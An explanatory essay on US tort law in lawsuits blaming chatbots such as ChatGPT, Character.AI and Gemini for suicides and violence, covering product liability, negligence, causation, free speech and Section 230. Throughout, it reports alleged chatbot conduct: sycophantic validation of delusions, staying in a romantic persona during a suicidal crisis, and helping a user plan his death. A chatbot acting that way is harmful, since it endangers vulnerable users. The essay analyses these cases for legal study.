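People in the United States who sue over a chatbot's part in a death or breakdown mostly rely on tort law, which lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The plaintiff (the person suing) must show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Because a claim fails if any element isn't proved, lawyers usually plead several claims about the same events.

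According to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*, the Raine family's claims against OpenAI include strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn, along with wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists similar claims but not wrongful death, because Lines is suing for himself.

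### Four claims and their elements

Strict product liability makes a company liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on California law, traces the idea to mass production. Buyers could no longer judge whether goods were safe, and they rarely dealt with the manufacturer. California Supreme Court Justice Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers could foresee dangers that the public could not, and could insure against them as a cost of doing business.

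A design defect is a danger that comes from a product's design, so every unit has it. Brakes that are too weak on every car of a model are a design defect, while a cracked brake on one car is a manufacturing defect. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people about a risk.

Negligence concerns the company's conduct rather than the product. The plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test that a sensible developer would have run. A wrongful death claim covers relatives' own losses and requires proof that some other wrong, such as negligence, caused the death. Lawyers often add a survival claim, which lets the estate sue for what the person suffered before dying.

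The table matches each element to the kind of fact about the loop that could help prove it.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | A fact that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design | The defendant made or sold a product | Millions of people use the same app |
| | The design was defective | The chatbot kept up a romantic persona during a crisis |
| | The defect was a substantial factor in the harm | The user took up the character's words about dying |
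| Strict liability for failure to warn | The company knew of the risk, or could have known | Its own research covered emotional reliance |
| | Ordinary users would not recognise the risk | Lay readers missed inflammatory replies that trained raters caught |
| | The company gave no adequate warning | Nobody told parents that safeguards can weaken in long chats |
| | The missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm | A parent would have taken the app away |
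| Negligence | The company owed a duty of reasonable care | It knew that distressed people confided in its chatbot |
| | It breached that duty | It released an update without testing for sycophancy |
| | The breach was a substantial factor in the harm | The user's messages darkened after the update |
| | The plaintiff suffered harm | A death, a psychotic episode or a lost job |
| Wrongful death | A wrongful act caused the death | Any of the claims above, if proved |
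| | The plaintiff is someone the law allows to sue | A parent, spouse or child |

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This helps show what the company knew from then on, but Adam Raine had died in April. His family would need evidence that OpenAI knew, or could have known, of the problem before his death.

A warning also has to reach someone who can use it. A message at sign-up may mean little to a user who, months later, is convinced that the chatbot loves him. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, even users who knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot behaves sometimes spiralled. Failure to warn is therefore probably a stronger claim when the warning should have gone to a parent, who isn't caught up in the conversation and can take the phone away.

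Negligence depends on what the company could reasonably have foreseen. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make in a case like Raine's, where OpenAI's software had classified hundreds of messages as self-harm content. It is probably strongest when the user never mentioned danger.

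Some plaintiffs argue negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as failing to take care. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the first eight coordinated cases against OpenAI use this theory. The petition to coordinate them cites California's laws on involuntary manslaughter and on encouraging suicide. The law on encouraging suicide covers deliberate encouragement, which is difficult to apply to software that has no intentions, so plaintiffs may have to show what people at OpenAI intended.

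Plaintiffs have also brought less common kinds of negligence claims. The Lines complaint alleges negligent undertaking, which means taking on a protective task and doing it badly. A company that scans messages for suicide risk and then does nothing with the results might fit that description. The rule would be awkward if it punished companies for monitoring at all, since a company that never monitored would escape this particular claim. In the Florida State case, the plaintiff pleads negligent entrustment, usually a claim against someone who hands a dangerous object to a person unfit to use it. She argues that OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account.

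### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

Strict liability applies to products, not services. If a chatbot is a service, the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless.

The usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. According to SCOCAblog, it defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Intangible things, such as electricity or software, can also qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

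OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The argument for calling it a service is that a chatbot is intangible, no two users have the same conversation, and any injury comes from words. Courts don't generally treat words and ideas as products, so a reader who acts on a bad idea in a book can't normally sue the publisher for selling a defective product.

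Ayanian adds in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service. However, the decision he cites comes from a 1984 tax dispute over software on punch cards, so it offers little guidance on who should pay when software injures someone.

The argument for calling a chatbot a product rests on the reasons for strict liability. A company builds one system and distributes it to millions of strangers, who can't inspect it. The company can test it, change it and insure against the harm it does. The complaint in the Florida State case also points out that OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a product.

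Personalisation gives OpenAI an argument that its chatbot is not a product, because the reply "Eight months of being invisible!" exists only for the lonely man, much as a therapist's advice exists only for one patient. But no person at the company wrote the reply or knew that he was lonely. An essay on SCOCAblog argues that a system is a product when it is mass-distributed and replaces human judgement, and gives an AI medical app as an example. This is a good answer to the comparison with a therapist, though the essay openly argues for extending the law.

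Judges have reached conflicting answers about other apps:

| App | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and others (California court, *K.G.M. v. Meta*) | Services, because nobody can touch them |
| The same kinds of platform (federal court in California) | Not products as a whole, but particular features can be |
| Facebook (California court, *Jacobs v. Meta*) | More like a service |
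| Snapchat (California court, *Neville v. Snap*) | "Product or service" is a false choice; too early to decide |
| Uber (two California courts) | Mainly a transport service |
| Uber (federal court applying California law) | A product |
| Lyft (Florida court, *Brookes v. Lyft*) | A product, for claims about defects in the app |

The *K.G.M.* court compared applying product law to social media with forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", and considered negligence more adaptable to new technology. The federal court considered each feature separately rather than giving one answer for the whole platform. This approach seems better suited to chatbots, because a missing age check is the same for every user, while what a chatbot says about loneliness varies.

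None of these rulings settles the question for chatbots in California. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023), the judge held that alleging the Uber app was a product was enough for the claim to go forward. She also noted that a trial court's written ruling sets no precedent.

### Design and ideas in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot comes from a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused on 21 May 2025 to dismiss most of Garcia's claims.

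Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, had argued that its app was a service and that product law doesn't cover ideas. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the precedents Conway considered on both sides. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother claimed that the video game Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product for that claim because the alleged harm came from its ideas. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, where a Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, the court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed.

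In her complaint, Garcia objected to both the app's content and its design. The content she objected to was sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide. AI Laws, a legal blog, identifies the disputed design choices as the lack of age verification, the lack of effective tools for excluding indecent content, and the characters' human-like cues. Garcia alleged that characters stuttered, appeared to type and often insisted they were real people.

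Conway reasoned that even if conversations with the characters had harmed Setzer, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her ruling is narrower than a holding that chatbots are always products.

The distinction is useful, but it is harder to apply cleanly to a chatbot than to Lyft. Lyft's app can distract a driver without expressing any idea, whereas a chatbot's design affects people mainly through the chatbot's words. Mortal Kombat was also violent only because someone designed it that way, so Conway's reasoning could cover more than she presumably intended.

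A practical test for this distinction is whether the plaintiff can describe the defect without quoting the chatbot. A missing age check passes easily, as does a system that detects suicidal messages but never acts on them. A persona that continues through a crisis is a closer case, because the rule "stay in character" is a design choice, while "please come home" is expression. A claim that a chatbot's philosophy was too bleak would be very hard to separate from the chatbot's ideas. This could be a problem for the Habib family, although they also allege that ChatGPT failed to intervene when Mathias was in danger.

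Garcia's failure-to-warn claim survived because she said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about the dangers. According to her complaint, the app was rated as suitable for children aged 12 and over until August 2024.

Conway's order also kept Google in the case. Google had not released Character.AI, but Garcia alleged that engineers at Google first built the underlying model and that Google later supplied computing power tailored to Character.AI's needs. Under Florida law, a component's maker can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in fitting it into a product and that makes the product defective. Conway found the allegations sufficient, though she noted that merely using similar, publicly available technology would not make Google a supplier. This part of the ruling therefore matters to companies that provide models for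 other firms' companion apps.

### What the order left open

A motion to dismiss comes before anyone has tested the evidence, so Conway had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true and ask whether they supported a plausible claim. She did not decide whether the app was defective, whether Google had known of a defect, or whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

Garcia's lawyers read the ruling more broadly. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) announced that the language model behind Character.AI is a product, leaving out the qualification about ideas and expressions. It also announced that the chatbot's replies are not protected speech, but Conway had only declined to decide "at this stage" that they were.

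The order is a federal trial judge's ruling on Florida law, so judges elsewhere, such as in California, can find it persuasive or ignore it. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a company that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early, and Conway refused in July 2025.

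*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits but warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The prediction looks right so far, though the warning is still untested.

The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, according to Rinkerman. The case therefore ended without a verdict or a decision from an appeals court, so the most important ruling on chatbot design rests on allegations that no jury examined. The settlement doesn't show whether the claims were strong or weak, because companies also settle to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or handing over internal documents.

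### California's two tests for a defective design

If a California court decides that ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

Under the consumer expectations test, a plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ayanian notes that the Raine family relies on this test. Soelberg's estate also argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions.

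This test works best when ordinary experience is enough to judge the product. Most people know that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but they may have no settled idea of how a chatbot should respond to someone in despair. Expectations also depend on the product. Someone who opens ChatGPT for homework probably doesn't expect it to discuss suicide for months. A child who starts a tragic romance on a role-play app may well expect the character to stay tragic, though a parent would expect the app to detect when the child stopped pretending.

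Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible when the company sold the product, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This rule is unusual and helps plaintiffs considerably.

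The *K.G.M.* court rejected both tests for social media because people use the platforms so differently. SCOCAblog argues in response that users may see different posts but all get the same underlying features. On a role-play app, a rule that characters never leave the story would also apply to every user.

### A worked example: staying in character during a crisis

Suppose a companion character stays in role after a user mentions suicide, as the character on Setzer's phone did.

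A plaintiff could propose several alternatives. The company could ban characters altogether, but this would take away something many people enjoy to fix a problem that arises in a small share of chats. It could end the chat and show a hotline number, which would be inexpensive but might leave a desperate person alone. The most promising alternative is probably for the chatbot to pause the story and keep talking with the user. It would say plainly that it is a computer program, ask whether the user is safe, and help them contact someone, and the story could resume another day.

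There is fairly good evidence that the first step, noticing the danger, is feasible today. In Liao and colleagues' tests, general assistants recognised suicide risk far more often than the companion apps did. But the relevant time is when the company sold the product. A test of 2026 models can't show what Character.AI could have done before Setzer's death in February 2024, so his family would have needed evidence about the software available then.

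National Law Review says a plaintiff may also struggle to identify the line of code that a safer design would change. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. This is less of a problem for the alternative described here, because a separate detector can check the user's messages and trigger the change of role. Engineers can measure how often it works without explaining why the model chose each word.

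The burden on other users is harder to judge. If signs of suicidal planning are as common on the app as on ChatGPT, the hypothetical detector described earlier would correctly flag 1,350 people in every million each week and wrongly flag about 10,000, many of whom would be writing sad fiction.

If leaving the role prevents serious harm for one in every 1,000 people the detector correctly flags, it would prevent about 1.35 cases per million users each week, with roughly 7,400 unnecessary interruptions for each case prevented. Most jurors would probably consider that worthwhile if each interruption only spoils a scene.

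The balance changes if some users depend on the character. In this example, the benefit would disappear if the interruption caused equally serious harm to one in 7,400 of the wrongly interrupted users. This seems unlikely for a brief pause, but more plausible for a design that cuts off access to a companion for weeks. The students who said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts are a reason to take this risk seriously.

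Nobody has measured either rate. In California, that uncertainty could hurt the company, because it has to prove that the benefits of the original design outweigh the risks. But the plaintiff must first show that staying in character helped cause the harm, which may be the hardest part.

A plaintiff who wants to win on this test should therefore propose a narrow change. If the plaintiff argues that the chatbot should not be warm, the company can present evidence about everyone a warm chatbot has comforted. The company has much less to defend if the plaintiff argues only that the chatbot should stop role-playing when a child says he wants to die.

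### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in *K.G.M. v. Meta* for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict matters for chatbots because it shows that jurors will hold a technology company responsible for psychological harm caused by its software. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that a New Mexico verdict the same month also went against social media companies.

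The California jury never considered the product liability claims, because the court had already ruled that the platforms were services rather than products. If a court rules the same way in the families' lawsuits against OpenAI, those lawsuits won't necessarily end, but the families will have to prove that the company was careless.

In some ways, OpenAI is more exposed to liability than Meta. Social media companies mostly arrange and recommend material that other people made, while ChatGPT writes its own replies. A complete chat log may also show exactly what the user read before a crisis, whereas years of scrolling are difficult to reconstruct.

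In other ways, the social media case was easier. Features such as infinite scroll and autoplay work the same way for everyone, and jurors can consider them without judging any particular post. In a chatbot case, the most disturbing evidence is usually what the chatbot said, so it is again hard to separate design from expression. The verdict also concerned addiction and its effects, so it doesn't show how a jury would treat one person's suicide after a few months of conversation.

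### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The largest test of these claims is under way in San Francisco. In November 2025, lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle eight lawsuits against OpenAI. Five were wrongful-death suits over people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs blamed the chatbot's persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability that could replace other people.

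Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for coordination on 3 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers 12 cases, including the eight in the petition, and recommends San Francisco as the site. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, perhaps because the plaintiffs had listed another that Murphy declined to include without proof of proper notice.

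When the lawsuits are coordinated, a single judge manages the shared evidence and legal arguments, which avoids contradictory rulings. The claims remain separate, so each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. Murphy's order paused arguments over whether the complaints were legally valid until a coordination judge took over.

That judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). MLex describes Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December.

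A central question in the litigation, according to The Focal, is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The court seems not to have ruled on it by early December 2026, and no trial date is public. If Schulman rules for OpenAI, the plaintiffs would probably lose their strict liability claims but could still pursue negligence. If he rules for the families, they would still have to prove a defect and its effect on each user. Either ruling would mainly affect these cases, unless an appeals court reviewed it.

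The newer lawsuits may also have less in common with the older ones. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* describes the litigation as being about GPT-4o. But according to the Habib family's lawsuit, Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, after OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT. Evidence about how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o may therefore be less useful to his family than to the Raines.

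### The separate case over Soelberg's death

In another lawsuit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg is suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because the state court already had the lawsuit over the death of Soelberg's mother. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

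The two lawsuits rely on many of the same conversations, but the state case concerns the killing of Suzanne Adams and the federal one concerns her son's suicide. Seeborg reasoned that the cases could end differently because a company's duty to warn depends on the risks it knows about, and OpenAI might have known more about the risk that a user would harm himself than about the risk that he would harm someone else.

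The judge's ruling only allows the federal case to continue alongside the state one. It doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it contributed to either death. But it means the two courts could reach different conclusions about OpenAI, even though the cases involve the same chatbot and the same user.

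## What defences do companies have?

A company can still win even if a court rules that its chatbot is a product. It can deny that the chatbot caused the harm, blame the user for breaking its rules, or invoke free speech or Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. If the victim never used the chatbot, the company can argue that it owed that person no duty. Judges have mostly considered these defences on motions to dismiss, and few of their rulings settle whether a defence succeeds.

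### Did the chatbot cause the death?

A plaintiff has to prove two kinds of causation. Factual cause concerns what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In California, the conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only cause. Legal cause, also called proximate cause, requires a close enough connection between the conduct and the harm for liability to be fair, which usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. If a careless driver makes you late and lightning strikes you at the bus stop, the driver is a factual cause of your injury but not a legal one.

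Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the death, because the person had chosen to die. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, however, a negligent defendant remains liable if its conduct brought on a mental illness that stopped the person from understanding the act or resisting the impulse. A hospital or jail can also be liable because it has a duty to protect people in its care. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who intends to cause serious distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim was sane. Some courts have since relaxed the rule further and mainly ask whether the suicide was foreseeable.

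*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) may help companies more. California's Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no legal duty to prevent a young man's suicide, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering help. A company could argue the same about a chatbot that anyone can talk to. But Nally's parents mainly complained that the counsellors had done too little, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death. In their complaint, quoted by Bloomberg Government, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". If the death was predictable, that would help them prove legal cause.

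The superseding-cause defence treats the person's final decision as independent of what the defendant did earlier. A feedback loop makes this defence harder to apply, because the chatbot's replies may have partly caused the person's state of mind. The spiralling user in the minimal model was unhappy before he opened the app, but he would have partly recovered without the chatbot's replies.

Under tort law, a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury, so a user's prior vulnerability is not a defence by itself. The company has a better argument if it can show that the user would have died anyway, though no one can test this directly.

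The loop also makes it hard to divide responsibility. The loop gain is the user's contribution multiplied by the chatbot's, so it has no natural split into percentages. Jurors can still assign percentages, but these would be based on blame rather than a measurement of cause.

None of this overcomes the older rule for every plaintiff. Someone whom a chatbot has led into psychosis may fit the exception for mental illness. A teenager who is in despair but understands what he is doing may not, so his family would probably need a court that focuses on foreseeability.

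### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI relies on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and on ChatGPT having directed him to help. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT about those earlier thoughts. This helps the company argue that he was already at risk, but it also means its chatbot had been warned.

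The referrals are also ambiguous evidence, because they show that ChatGPT tried to direct him to help, but a jury would also have to consider what it wrote between them. Google makes a similar defence in a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man whose father alleges that two months with its chatbot Gemini ended in violent "missions" and suicide. Google says that Gemini told him it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Liao and colleagues' tests suggest that a chatbot can recognise a risk and still respond unsafely elsewhere in the conversation.

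OpenAI also says that Adam broke its terms of use. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* lists three rules: he needed a parent's permission, users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and they may not bypass its safety measures. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the filing as attributing the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

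"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in that list. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is evidence that the company foresaw such use. The rule about parental permission is also a weak defence, because it protects few teenagers if the company doesn't check that they have permission.

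The claim about bypassing safeguards is stronger, because a company can't easily protect someone who deliberately disguises his requests. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports the reply of Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, that OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, so even if he disguised some requests, he did not disguise all of them.

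The company also blames his "failure to heed warnings" and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", according to 1001rss. Even if these arguments don't defeat the lawsuit, they could reduce what OpenAI has to pay, because California juries can divide fault between the parties and lower the damages in proportion. Juries judge a child against a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, which is a lenient standard for a 16-year-old in crisis. Blaming others could also backfire with jurors if "others" means his parents. And if his distress was obvious to other people, the family can ask why OpenAI did not act on it.

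No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### Are a chatbot's replies protected speech?

The First Amendment limits what the government can do, but it also applies to private lawsuits because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. Character Technologies relied on it in *Garcia*, arguing that courts had dismissed similar lawsuits over music, films, television and video games (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

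One such case is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which the parents of a 19-year-old blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for his suicide. A California appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that the songs would lose protection as incitement only if they were intended to cause a listener's imminent suicide and were likely to do so. A plaintiff would struggle to meet that test against a chatbot, which has no intentions. But a chatbot may answer someone who has just said he wants to die, whereas Osbourne recorded the same songs for everyone and could not hear a listener's reply.

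The company also argued that users have a right to receive the chatbot's words, and Judge Conway let it assert that right on their behalf, according to the Free Speech Center. Eric Goldman, a law professor, suggests on his blog that a company might prefer this argument because claiming to be the publisher of the replies would make it harder to deny being the publisher in a defamation case. He is uncomfortable, though, with celebrating a listener's right to receive words when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and used them for self-harm. Still, millions of other users have an interest in what chatbots can write, and a large damages award could affect them too.

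Conway then declined to hold "at this stage" that the replies were speech. She thought the company had listed other protected media without explaining how a chatbot resembled them. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that it had failed "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this a "punt", which seems fair, because she left the company free to make a better argument later, though the settlement meant it never had to.

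Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett questioned whether the First Amendment protects an algorithm's decisions when no human made the expressive choice. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project go further, arguing that a chatbot's output is not protected speech because it lacks the human intention that expression requires. The plaintiffs in the Gemini case likewise argue that the outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

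Goldman calls Conway's doubt "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong". In his view, words strung together are speech by definition, and the real question is who is speaking. He also notes that Barrett's opinion isn't binding law, and points to an Illinois ruling that rejected, on First Amendment grounds, claims about addiction to the game platform Roblox. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the *Garcia* decision. The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that early rulings about a new technology can shape the law long afterwards.

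Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, reaches the same conclusion about current law but objects to its consequences. She argues that the Supreme Court used to protect the free circulation of information but since the 1970s has increasingly protected the speaker's editorial control instead. Under that approach, AI-generated content remains protected despite its harms. Mei thinks this trend threatens to separate the First Amendment from its democratic purposes, and that the doctrine needs rebuilding.

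The plaintiffs' claim that chatbot output isn't speech seems hard to defend. If it were true, the First Amendment would apparently not stop a government from banning chatbots that criticise it. The output also reflects some human intention, because people at the company chose the training data, wrote the system prompt and decided which replies to reward.

Plaintiffs can accept that the replies are speech and still sue over the app's design, such as a missing age check. Goldman rejects this distinction too, because he considers an app's design part of its maker's expression and sees no way to discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. He added that, "until we hear otherwise", the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. That no longer holds for every site, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check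 visitors' ages. His broader objection that design is expression still has force against a claim about a chatbot's persona, but much less against one about ignored suicide alerts.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a company's own model writes?

Section 230 offers companies less help with chatbots than with social media. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". As *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* notes, the statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A Facebook user who posts a threat is the provider of that information, but ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own system.

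Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told The Washington Post in 2023 that it would not be a defence for content ChatGPT creates, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner also says in *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* that the statute fits generative AI less well than user posts.

The counter-argument is that a model transforms other people's material, because it learned from text they wrote and the user's prompt steers its output. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes AI systems as possible conduits for speech from the training data, the developers' training methods and random variation. It concludes that whether Section 230 applies depends closely on a system's technical design, and considers designs ranging from a tool that only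 quotes its sources to a model trained on human feedback.

The counter-argument works fairly well for a tool that only quotes its sources, much like a search engine, but badly for a companion character that writes "please come home", because the character isn't quoting anyone and the company's training shaped how it writes. Some words in a chat may come from the user, though. If Setzer did rewrite some of his character's replies, as Character.AI says, the company would have a better claim to protection for those edits.

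Immunity would also leave victims worse off than they are with social media. Someone defamed in a Facebook post usually can't sue Facebook, but can sue the person who wrote the post. When a chatbot defames someone, there may be no one to sue except the company. Law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, warns that immunity for defamatory AI output would "completely cut off any recourse". Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage investment in specific safety measures.

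Section 230 and the First Amendment are also hard to combine as defences. A company that calls the chatbot's replies its own expression comes close to admitting that it created them, and Section 230 doesn't protect content that a company creates itself. This may be another reason for companies to emphasise users' rights.

No court appears to have decided, by early December 2026, whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies in a case about suicide or violence. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, by a lawyer who represents plaintiffs, said in February that no court had explicitly extended the statute to generative AI output. The closest rulings concern other uses of AI:

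| Case | What the AI did | Ruling on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) | Moderated users' posts | Still protects the company |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Allegedly helped write fraudulent investment ads | Doesn't protect Meta at this stage |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Allegedly spread similar ads | Protects Meta |

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Ryan* with *Bouck*, and *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares *Bouck* with *Suddeth*. In these cases, companies fairly consistently kept their protection when AI sorted or spread other people's material and lost it when AI allegedly wrote some of the material. But the *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost because the court held that federal securities law barred their claims. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that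 the *Bouck* court made no findings about what had happened.

Lawsuits over a chatbot's own words can go ahead without a ruling on these new questions. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss an activist's claim that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to sexual assault and white supremacy. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later, according to Claims Journal (2026). Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many of the first chatbot lawsuits also rest on theories that don't depend on Section 230.

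Section 230 has also become less useful for ending a case early. In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the statute is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. In *Section 230*, a series of posts on Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon object that the statute's main value was in ending weak cases before they became expensive. A company that expects to win eventually may now have more reason to settle.

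### What does a company owe to people who never used the chatbot?

Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, a student, has pleaded not guilty to their murder. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Joshi says that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

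People generally have no legal duty to warn others about a dangerous person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The exception depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a Florida appeals court declined to adopt it in 1991. A claim by Joshi based only on a duty to warn would therefore be difficult, even if a court accepted that a chatbot can resemble a therapist.

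OpenAI argues that it could not have known about the plan. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) supports the company, saying that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously suggest murder. For example, a student who asks when the student union is busy usually wants to avoid a queue. Joshi's complaint argues that OpenAI "should have realized" where the questions, taken together, would lead, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

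The complaint is right that a company that checks only single messages will miss some threats, just as it can miss escalation. But a jury would already know which user turned out to be dangerous, while a detector has to pick that user out from millions of people asking similar questions. A duty to have trained staff review conversations that mention both weapons and crowded places would be easier to justify than a duty to report every suspicious combination of topics to the police.

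OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment as a defence. Joshi replies that the amendment can't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not seem to have published a ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case.

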